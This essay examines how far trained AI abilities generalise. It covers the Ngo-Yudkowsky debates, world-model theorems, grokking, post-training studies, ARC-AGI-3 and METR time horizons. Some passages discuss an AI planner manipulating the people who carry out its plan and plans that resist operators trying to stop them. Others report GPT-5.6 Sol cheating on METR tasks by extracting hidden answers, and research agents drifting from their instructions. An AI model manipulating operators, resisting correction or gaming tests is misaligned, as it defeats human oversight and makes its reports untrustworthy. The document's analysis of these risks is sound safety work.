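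Yudkowsky offered a counterexample from memory. Transformer-XL, a language model, had trained with an attention window of about 380 tokens (the fragments of text that it reads) and then coped with about 4,000. Neither he nor Ngo found a tenfold stretch surprising, but a hundredfold stretch would have slightly surprised Ngo and not Yudkowsky. The difference matters because an AI trained on one-day tasks could work for ten days if its memory stretched tenfold, but for more than three months if it stretched a hundredfold.

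He did think it sensible to keep an AI's attention window no longer than the job needs. That would not be enough by itself, because traces of earlier events can survive in whatever the AI reads next. Ngo thought training was unlikely to produce something as complicated as self-modelling by accident. Yudkowsky worried that an AI doing science might already be very close to modelling itself, and could start doing so by accident if it were even slightly useful.

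Scientific work might also need persistent motivation. In the later conversation, Ngo described two views of discovery. In one, a scientist has to pursue hypotheses and tests with a good deal of purpose. In the other, progress depends on flashes of insight from pattern matching, with little connection to any goal. Yudkowsky said that only the first view was true, because insights come to people who were looking in the right sort of place or whose intuitions had been trained by past success and failure. Ngo replied that this might be because evolution had hardly optimised humans for science. In sport, a coach can tell a player what to practise, but the player's performance depends almost entirely on trained intuition. If science can work like that, people could supply much of the direction and leave the insight to the AI.

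Ngo hopes that these traits all come in degrees, so an AI could have enough of them for research but not enough to take over the world. That is plausible if the AI's makers want it to stay limited. But long memory and persistence are useful in almost any job, so companies have good reasons to deliberately train AIs to have them.

Yudkowsky also doubted that great scientific talent stays narrow. He pointed out that von Neumann had political opinions and helped develop the theory of utility functions, which describe what an agent prefers. This is weak evidence about AI, because von Neumann had the same evolutionary history as other humans.

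### A planner for imagined situations

On 8 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a system that takes a situation and a goal and writes a plan to reach the goal. Suppose it receives only imaginary situations. Somebody asks how the owner of an invented shipping company could gain control of an invented port, and the system proposes buying up debts, bribing an inspector and starting a strike at a rival firm. This is consequentialist planning, since the system picks the plan for its predicted results, but the system isn't trying to make anything happen. It has problem-solving skills, but Ngo said in his summary that a consequentialist also uses those skills to choose actions that achieve its goals.

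Yudkowsky said such a planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous. A shell command is a typed instruction that tells a computer to run a program. If someone gave the planner a description of a real port and passed its output to a program that can send emails and move money, the result would be a real strike, with no change inside the planner. He also doubted that putting people in between would help much, since a DNA sequence does the same thing in a laboratory whether the AI sends it there or a person reads it and emails it.

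He granted that an AI which planned only for imaginary situations would be noticeably less dangerous, because it would not be optimising the real world. But training a system on imaginary situations might not make it care only about those. And a plan that would kill its operators in an imaginary laboratory might also kill them in a real one.

This safety margin is even smaller for a pivotal act. The makers need a plan that works in the real world, so they have to describe the real world to the planner. Their remaining protection is that they can read the plan and refuse to carry it out. That protection is substantial if they can understand the plan, but poor if they asked for the plan because no human could have thought of it.

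Soares, who moderated the conversations, argued in his notes of 12 September that a plan can be dangerous whatever its author wants. A plan that forces history into a narrow course has to survive surprises, so it will include ways of getting back on target, like a laser that refocuses when it passes through fog. Those corrections would also counter people who change their minds and try to stop the plan.

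In the conversation on 8 September, Ngo asked whether training could get an AI to spend 99% of its time on the technical problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% is lethal if the AI is designing nanotechnology, and that the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished a thought about how to kill its operators. If the AI thinks for the equivalent of 10,000 hours, 1% gives it 100 hours to work on a plot.

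The split would still do some good. An AI that seldom practised manipulation would probably be worse at it. If people could read its reasoning, and the manipulative 1% were spread evenly through it, a random sample of 300 passages would have a 95% chance of including at least one manipulative passage. But a low average share of manipulation doesn't limit the harm that a single good manipulative idea could do. Yudkowsky also objected that the AI need not divide its thoughts into honest engineering and manipulation, and might simply choose outputs that lead to the result it wants.

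Ngo summarised this as a claim that no training could produce the split. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the kinds of training people would come up with first, in the few months or years before somebody else destroyed the world. Their disagreement is therefore partly about how much time people will have to find a better kind.

### What the theorems prove

Part of the dispute has a mathematical counterpart. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that, for a certain class of decisions, an agent that does well in enough different conditions must have learned how its environment works.

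Imagine an agent that bets each day on whether it will rain and scores a point when it is right. An observer wants to find p, the natural chance of rain. The observer tells the agent that a machine will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone, so that

chance of rain = q + (1 − q) × p

An agent that always makes the best bet will switch from "dry" to "rain" when this chance passes 50%. If it switches at q = 37.5%, then p must be 20%, so the observer can learn this fact about the weather from the agent's bets alone.

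An agent similarly has to know which way causation runs to bet well no matter how people interfere. A low barometer reading goes with rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain. An agent that has learned only the correlation will bet on rain after somebody pushes the needle, and will tend to lose.

Richens and Everitt allow every mixture of local interventions, which are changes to a variable that don't depend on the other variables. In almost all environments, the best decisions under all these mixtures are enough to work out the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects the agent's score. If the decisions fall slightly short of the best, the model recovered from them has small errors, which grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall. The proof assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place, that the best decision depends on conditions, and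 that the decision cannot change the other things that determine the score, just as a bet cannot change the weather.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn to agents whose actions do change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. The agent has to reach goals with up to n successive stages, and must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, an observer can recover P from the agent's choices with

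error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of a robot's pushes. An observer lets the robot choose between two goals, for example opening the door at most 60 times in 100 pushes or more than 60 times, and sets up the task so that the robot's first move shows its choice. A good robot will choose "more than 60". As the observer raises the number, the robot will switch to the other goal at about 70, so the observer can estimate how often the door opens. For goals of up to 101 stages, the formula limits the error in this estimate to about 6.5 percentage points for a perfect robot and about 9.2 points for one that succeeds only half as often.

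The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that it fails for an agent that only has to get the best immediate outcome. A robot like this must know that pushing works better than kicking, but not how often either works. Even an agent with long goals may know little about rare events. If something has a 0.1% chance of happening, a perfect agent with 101-stage goals could be wrong by 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the true chance. An error that size would be a problem in an AI designing something that must not fail even once.

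A "world model" in these theorems is information that an observer could extract from the agent's choices. The proofs do not establish that the agent contains a simulator or consults one before it acts. They do support one of Yudkowsky's claims, that an agent can't succeed flexibly at long tasks without learning a good deal about its environment. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for any objective that depends on the same variables. This is close to what worries Yudkowsky about the hypothetical planner, since somebody could keep the model and swap the goal. But having a model doesn't force a system to pursue goals of its own, so Ngo's knowledgeable but unambitious AI remains possible.

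The theorems also don't show that skill in one environment transfers to another. They assume an agent that already does well under a wide range of conditions or goals, and conclude that it has a model. A proof of transfer would have to start with success in one environment and derive success in another. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the 2025 theorem concerns a single fixed environment. A robot could master every door in one building and be unable to open those in the next. Richens and Everitt let conditions change, but not in ways that introduce new variables.

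In both cases the agent is also told which task or change it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies what an agent must store in memory if it isn't told and has only its own experience to go on. According to the same paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the causal result to sequences of decisions that do affect the outcome. The theorems still don't cover an enzyme designer that moves on to molecular motors if its simulator never included friction, fuel or moving parts as variables.

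## How far do trained abilities carry into unfamiliar problems?

No theorem shows that a system that designs enzymes well will also design molecular motors well, so we have to train a system and test it on something else to find out how far an ability carries over. Even a high score doesn't show whether the system has learned a general procedure or a large collection of tricks. Researchers have, however, worked out the procedure that one very small network learned.

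### A network that adds by turning a dial

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, because they subtract 12 whenever the total reaches 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do the same on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) and tested it on the rest.

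The network received the numbers as 113 arbitrary symbols. By the end of training, it got almost every unseen sum right, and Nanda and colleagues examined its weights to find out how. A twelve-hour clock is enough to illustrate the network's method.

1. The network turns each number into an angle. On a twelve-hour dial each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine.
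2. It adds the angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 270° and 150°, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle of two o'clock. There is no need to subtract 12, because going past the top of the dial has the same effect.

3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the total. Two o'clock scores 1, while one o'clock and three o'clock score 0.87, so two o'clock wins.

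On a dial with 113 hours, neighbouring answers are only 3.2° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network solves this by using several hands that turn at different speeds. On a hand that turns 35 times as fast, the same two answers are 112° apart and the wrong one scores −0.37. Some other wrong answer will score close to 1 on the fast hand, but the network adds up the scores from all the hands, and only the right answer scores 1 on every hand. Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the calculation. The network failed when they removed the speeds it was using, but removing other speeds did no harm.

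The method works on unseen pairs because each number has its own angle, whatever number it is paired with. The number 9, for example, comes first in about 34 of the training sums, which is plenty to determine its angle. The trigonometric identities then hold for any two angles.

A new modulus, though, requires a new dial. On a clock with 97 hours, 97 has to point the same way as 0, but the network has placed it most of the way round a 113-hour dial. Using that dial gives wrong answers, just as adding 9 and 5 on a twelve-hour clock gives 2 when the answer on a ten-hour clock is 4. Somebody who understood the method would draw a new dial, but the network needs more training to do so.

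The network first memorised the training sums, so it answered those correctly while still failing on the others. The dial developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, which training later removed. The score on unseen sums rose sharply only after that, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. This is a small example of the process Yudkowsky expects, in which one reusable procedure replaces many separate answers. The replacement depended on a training penalty for large weights, which was high when the network kept thousands of memorised answers.

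Parts of such a procedure can be useful elsewhere. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that layers moved from a network that had learned modular addition helped a new network learn multiplication, and that layers trained on multiplication sped up the learning of addition. The representations of the individual numbers did not transfer in this way.

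*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) suggests a reason. It found that a network can multiply by turning the problem into addition. For example, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. 3² leaves a remainder of 2, and 3⁴ leaves 4. To multiply 2 by 4, the network can add the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1, just as 2 × 4 = 8 does. The part that adds angles can be the same for multiplication as for addition, but the numbers have to go in different places on the dial.

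Even a fully general procedure can fail on a closely related task because one part of it is unsuitable. That is encouraging when the AI can be given some extra training on the new task. But it would be much less encouraging if the new task were a pivotal act, because the AI would have to detect the unsuitable part by itself.

### Right answers from narrow rules

Large language models seem to do arithmetic less elegantly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) examined the insides of several models as they answered short sums in a single step. They swapped the activity of individual neurons between sums to see which neurons affected the answer, then worked out what made each of those neurons respond.

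Most of the important neurons followed narrow rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron might respond to results between 150 and 180 by raising the scores of all answers in that range. Another might favour answers ending in 8. Neither can do the subtraction, but both raise the score of 158. Some neurons follow more than one rule. Nikankin and colleagues class one neuron both as favouring answers written 5, 05 or 005 and as responding to results from 4 to 6. When they switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum, the model did worse than when they switched off the same number of neurons at random.

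Overlapping rules can produce the right answer to a sum the model has never seen, which memorisation can't do, but they aren't guaranteed to cover every sum, as the dial algorithm is. The finding is about answers a model gives immediately. A model that writes out a long subtraction digit by digit can follow the schoolbook method and use its narrow rules only for the small steps.

A system can also be extremely accurate and still lack the principle that a scientist would most want from it. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling apples:

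force = G × (mass of one body) × (mass of the other) ÷ distance²

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated solar systems and had it predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were very accurate, so it had at least matched Kepler.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had also learned Newton's law of gravity by training it briefly on a new task, stating the force acting on a planet. Many rules can fit a small amount of data, so a system's answers after such training show which rules it already tends to use. If the transformer had been using gravity to predict the orbits, a few examples should have been enough for it to get the forces right. Instead, its forces were badly wrong. The formulas that the researchers fitted to its answers were nonsensical and changed from one sample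 of solar systems to another.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. A network trained on lists of moves tended to treat two positions alike if they allowed the same next moves, even if the pieces were arranged differently. Knowing which moves are allowed is enough to predict a legal move, but not to count the pieces. They also found that networks that did better on this type of test were better at learning new tasks that depended on the underlying rules.

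*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examined why the orbit model had failed even though it was about the size of GPT-2 and had trained on as many as 20 billion tokens. The researchers first treated positions as continuous quantities and added noise to the training data, and the transformer learned to fit ellipses. They then limited it to the last few positions of each planet. It could no longer fit an ellipse with so little history, and it developed internal representations of force.

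This result partly supports Ngo's argument that humans became good at unfamiliar tasks because evolution gave them so little room to inherit answers, since here too less memory led to a more general solution. The result also complicates Yudkowsky's suggestion of keeping an AI's attention window short for safety, because a short window may lead the AI to learn deeper principles. But the researchers knew which restriction to try because they already knew Newton's law, in which a planet's next movement depends on where everything is now and how fast it is going. Nobody can choose a restriction this way for a science that doesn't exist yet.

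### Does practice in one subject help in another?

These networks learned everything from scratch. Language model developers usually start with a base model, which has learned to predict an enormous amount of text, and then train it further, which is called post-training. This may be supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy worked answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it gets a reward for correct answers.

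*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same model. In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. It trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then took a test in which they were worth 11, 12 and 13. When a king is worth 10, a hand of king, nine, four and ace makes 24 by addition (10 + 9 + 4 + 1). When a king is worth 13, the same sum gives 27, so the model needs another solution, such as 9 × 4 − (13 − 1). In another task, the model had to follow directions through city streets, given as compass points in one version and as left and right in the other.

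| Success under the changed rules | Before this training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers almost destroyed an ability the model already had. Reinforcement learning improved it, though only slightly in the card game. Chu and colleagues also trained the model on pictures of black cards and tested it on red ones. Its success rate on the red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with supervised fine-tuning. The change of colour mattered a good deal for this model, and how much depended on the training method, whereas Yudkowsky thought it almost certain that a network trained to drive red cars could also drive blue ones.

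However, reinforcement learning worked only after Chu and colleagues used some supervised fine-tuning to get the model to give its answers in a usable form.

Reinforcement learning's advantage may also come less from trial and error than from the choice of problems. Suppose a model attempts each problem eight times, and training compares the attempts with one another. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the comparison shows no difference and the model learns nothing from that problem, so it learns mainly from problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that this accidental filtering explains much of the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The researchers filtered the examples for supervised fine-tuning by difficulty and got much better results on unfamiliar cases. They also note that fine-tuning a small model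 on a stronger model's answers can sometimes match or beat reinforcement learning.

Changing the value of a king is a small step compared with changing the subject. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models that had become good at mathematics. They wanted to know whether these models had also improved at science questions, coding, planning, conversation and following instructions. They used a measure that they call the Transferability Index, which is roughly

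index = relative gain on other tasks ÷ relative gain in mathematics

If a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60, a gain of 50%, and its score on other tasks rises from 50 to 55, a gain of 10%, the index is 0.2. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at other tasks.

Some of the models carried their gains over to other subjects and some did not. Their makers had used different data and methods, so comparing the models couldn't show why. Huan and colleagues therefore trained one base model only on mathematics, once with reinforcement learning and once with fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning version kept or improved its other abilities, while the fine-tuned version lost some of them. Training on mathematics can therefore improve a model's answers to science questions, but it can also make the model worse at conversation.

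### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

A model could improve in all these tests without learning to do anything new. Perhaps the base model could already solve the problems occasionally and training only made it do so more often. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by letting models try each problem up to hundreds of times. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

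1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. Given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both at least once. Suppose reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 80% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate rises from 2% to 40% with one attempt per problem, but falls from 99% to 50% with 256.

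Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures when both had only a few attempts. When both had many attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. The base models also sometimes produced the same kind of reasoning that the trained models used. Six popular reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new ways of reasoning, but the makers of an AI for a pivotal act wouldn't have a stronger model to use.

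Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on hard mathematics problems and found genuine solutions, so lucky guesses don't explain all the correct answers that models reach when given hundreds of attempts. Such guesses are also rare in coding because a program has to pass a set of tests.

However, greater reliability can matter as much as a new ability. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a chain of 20 steps about 1% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but nobody would have said it could solve the problem. Reliability is especially important for long tasks.

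Reinforcement learning can take a system beyond what it could do at the start. AlphaZero began with random moves and became skilled at Go. But it could improve gradually over millions of games, whereas a language model that never solves a hard problem gets no reward to learn from. If its chance of success on each attempt is one in a million, it will almost certainly fail even with 256 attempts.

One remedy is a curriculum, which starts with easier problems to raise the chance of success on harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can take models beyond the base model's abilities. If so, the limit that Yue and colleagues found comes from the usual way of training, not from reinforcement learning itself. But a curriculum needs a series of problems leading up to the hard one, and for designing a pivotal act, someone would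 have to find problems that an AI could practise safely.

### Games without instructions

Few tests pose problems as unfamiliar as those in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a handful of controls, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. In one maze-like game, the player has to work out how to get past guards and moving patrols. The games contain no words or numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people with no preparation have solved all of them.

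The score depends on how quickly the player learns. For each completed level it is

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. A player who needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games.

At the release in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.50%. A run ends when the AI has used about five times as many actions as a typical person, so any level it completes is worth at least about 4%. With an average of 0.50%, Opus 4.6 must have completed at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels counting for more. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored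 62.7%. An AI that completed every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would get about the same score, so Astra didn't necessarily fail at over a third of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a second score for Astra, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations so the model could keep using them. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an earlier finding that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6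 Sol's score.

The 62.7% is the figure to compare with other companies' models. Some news coverage compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different tests. The higher score is still a real result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general features that all customers can use but rules out software that contains knowledge of the benchmark. The Provider Adapter helps the model remember what it has worked out, but contains no instructions on how to play.

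Results are very different when the software does contain a strategy. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. The harness raised the score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another game. The researchers' insight into a few games didn't carry over to the rest, whereas Astra had to find the rules of each game for itself.

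With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in using fewer actions. Astra wrote down the state of each game in its own algebraic shorthand, tracked the rules it had discovered, and planned several moves ahead. It also used a lot of computing. The run cost about $17,000 for 55 games, or $315 a game, compared with about $13 for a human player. Paying for that much computing to reduce the number of trials would be worthwhile for a designer whose experiments cost $1 million each.

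These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI systems can only repeat what they have seen. The ARC-AGI-3 paper said that machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation" leading to major innovations were still well out of reach. Astra has since shown the efficient adaptation, though not the innovations. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the real world is messier. Every move in the games also gets an immediate response, while a chemist may wait months to learn whether an idea works.

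OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz considers more intelligent but less useful in many ways (*AI #197*). A later model can hardly improve on 99.9%, so further evidence about unfamiliar problems will have to come mostly from harder tests.

### How unfamiliar was the test?

Companies say little about their training data, so outsiders interpreting such a score have to guess what the model had already learned. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, sums up Google's description of that model's data as the usual variety of sources. If the data included the test or discussions of its answers, which researchers call contamination, the model may only have had to remember the answers.

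There is good evidence that at least one model was trained on material from earlier ARC puzzles. People see those puzzles as coloured grids, but language models receive them as tables of digits. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the instructions didn't mention the benchmark or any colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code.

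Keeping the test secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the problems are new in kind. A company can have a model invent and solve puzzles like the public ones, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a secret puzzle may be very similar to several that the model has practised. The training distribution would then include the test, even though nobody had leaked it. Similarly, a ship's deck would be unfamiliar to the warehouse robot that had seen only three buildings, but it might not be if engineers had trained the robot in 100,000 simulated places, including ferries and oil rigs.

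*ARC-AGI-3* describes several precautions against this. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games mostly use different mechanics. The designers also regarded two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. These precautions make it harder to prepare for the private games by practising on the public ones, but a company could still have trained its model on thousands of other unexplained games.

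ARC Prize credited Claude Opus 5's benchmark score to better reasoning, but Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format had become public. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 on those games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Witness is only one small benchmark, but the result shows why a second, independent test is useful.

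The experiments with modular addition and orbits avoid both difficulties. The researchers generated all the training data themselves, so they know which sums the network hadn't seen and that the orbit model had never been trained to calculate forces. But these networks are tiny compared with Astra, and large models may not fail in the same ways.

Post-training experiments that compare versions of the same model can show what a particular kind of training adds, but not how far a problem is from everything the model has seen. Chu and colleagues had no full list of what their base model had read, and it had very likely met card games that involve making 24. But they applied both training methods to the same model, so its earlier reading can't by itself explain why one version improved and the other got worse. The same is true of the experiment in which Huan and colleagues trained one model in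 two ways, but not of their survey of more than 20 models. Yue and colleagues similarly compared each trained model with its own base model.

An AI doesn't always need to apply its abilities to unfamiliar problems. A company can sometimes train it on so many kinds of problem that the one the company cares about becomes familiar. This is feasible for games, because a computer can generate and score millions of them, but much harder for molecular machines, which have no equally reliable simulator.

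## Do skills learned on short tasks extend to open-ended research?

A research project may take months, and at the start nobody may know what a good result would look like. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that an agent (an AI that acts through tools, for example by running programs and reading the output) might lose track of a long experiment if it had been trained only on short ones, much as GPT-3 lost track in long texts.

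Long research takes more than memory. A chemist might have an enzyme that stops working when it gets warm. She must decide whether to find out why or look for another enzyme. In the third week, she must remember why she ruled something out in the first week. She also has to notice when an approach isn't working, and when a good result came from a dirty test tube. A task that takes an afternoon tests little of this, because whoever set it has already chosen the question and decided what counts as an answer.

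### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which goes roughly like this:

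1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from two to four.
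4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient example. A LessWrong post, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's original figures for it, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Two points are enough to fix a curve of this kind:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ 137 minutes)^0.815)

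| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The curve falls slowly, so an agent can sometimes do long tasks well before it can reliably do short ones. Extrapolating the curve roughly to 99% success gives a task length of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks. But anyone who needs a step done right the first time should care more about the top of the table than the middle.

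On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% chance of success doesn't mean a 50% chance on every task. Trying again helps only on the tasks with mixed results, and only if somebody can tell which attempt worked.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for a capable person who is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, not how long an agent can run by itself. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

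### From minutes to a day and a half

By METR's figures, the 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and then to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That is a 200-fold rise in three years, or a doubling every four and a half months. METR had earlier found a doubling every seven months since 2019, though its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) already suggested that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024.

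In May 2026, METR added an estimate of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The original tasks ran from one second to 16 hours, and METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point to place it accurately. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on the few it fails, and one pass more or less could shift it by hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is therefore safer to quote than any METR measurement above 16 hours.

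Estimates of shorter horizons are uncertain too. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 137 minutes to 214, though the model was the same. Most of the new estimates were still within the old margins of error, because those margins were so wide. METR later corrected an error that had inflated some recent estimates by up to a fifth.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score depends heavily on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a bug or breaking the rules of the task (METR, 2026). In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

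Even if METR's measurements were perfect, they would cover only self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

### Six days on a real research question

A test of open-ended research needs a question whose answer nobody can look up and a judge who knows the question well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question, and the researchers who had written the paper graded what the agent wrote.

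One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives an unfamiliar kind of data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, an additional GPU budget, its own computer and web access. It could delegate work to other agents and keep a research log.

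The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. The researchers had to fix only one bug for them. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had asked their coauthors whether the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve, and nine of the eleven who answered expected that they would.

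The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The coauthors' median forecast had been a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

The agents' first ideas were much like those of the human authors, but the agents tested them on small, often hand-made datasets and dropped them too soon. If a small test would confirm a correct idea only 30% of the time, an agent that gives up after one failed test will discard a correct idea 70% of the time. The agents always started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a weaker one. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the author who graded its paper called "a huge leap".

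Each agent could get a review from another agent that saw only the finished paper, and none of these reviews recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but mixed them in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never reconsidered the design. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

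The agents mostly lacked the judgement to see which ideas deserved a proper test and when to start again. This differs from the failure Ngo described, because they kept a project going for six days and knew what it was about. They still drifted from their instructions. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours, and both exceeded the page limit.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed similarly, so the weakness doesn't seem limited to one model or one set of tools. But we can't infer from the experiment how often an agent would succeed on an easier question.

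A newer result is similar. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some other abilities kept improving exponentially.

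### What the companies measure

AI companies can watch agents do real research, but they are judging their own products. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

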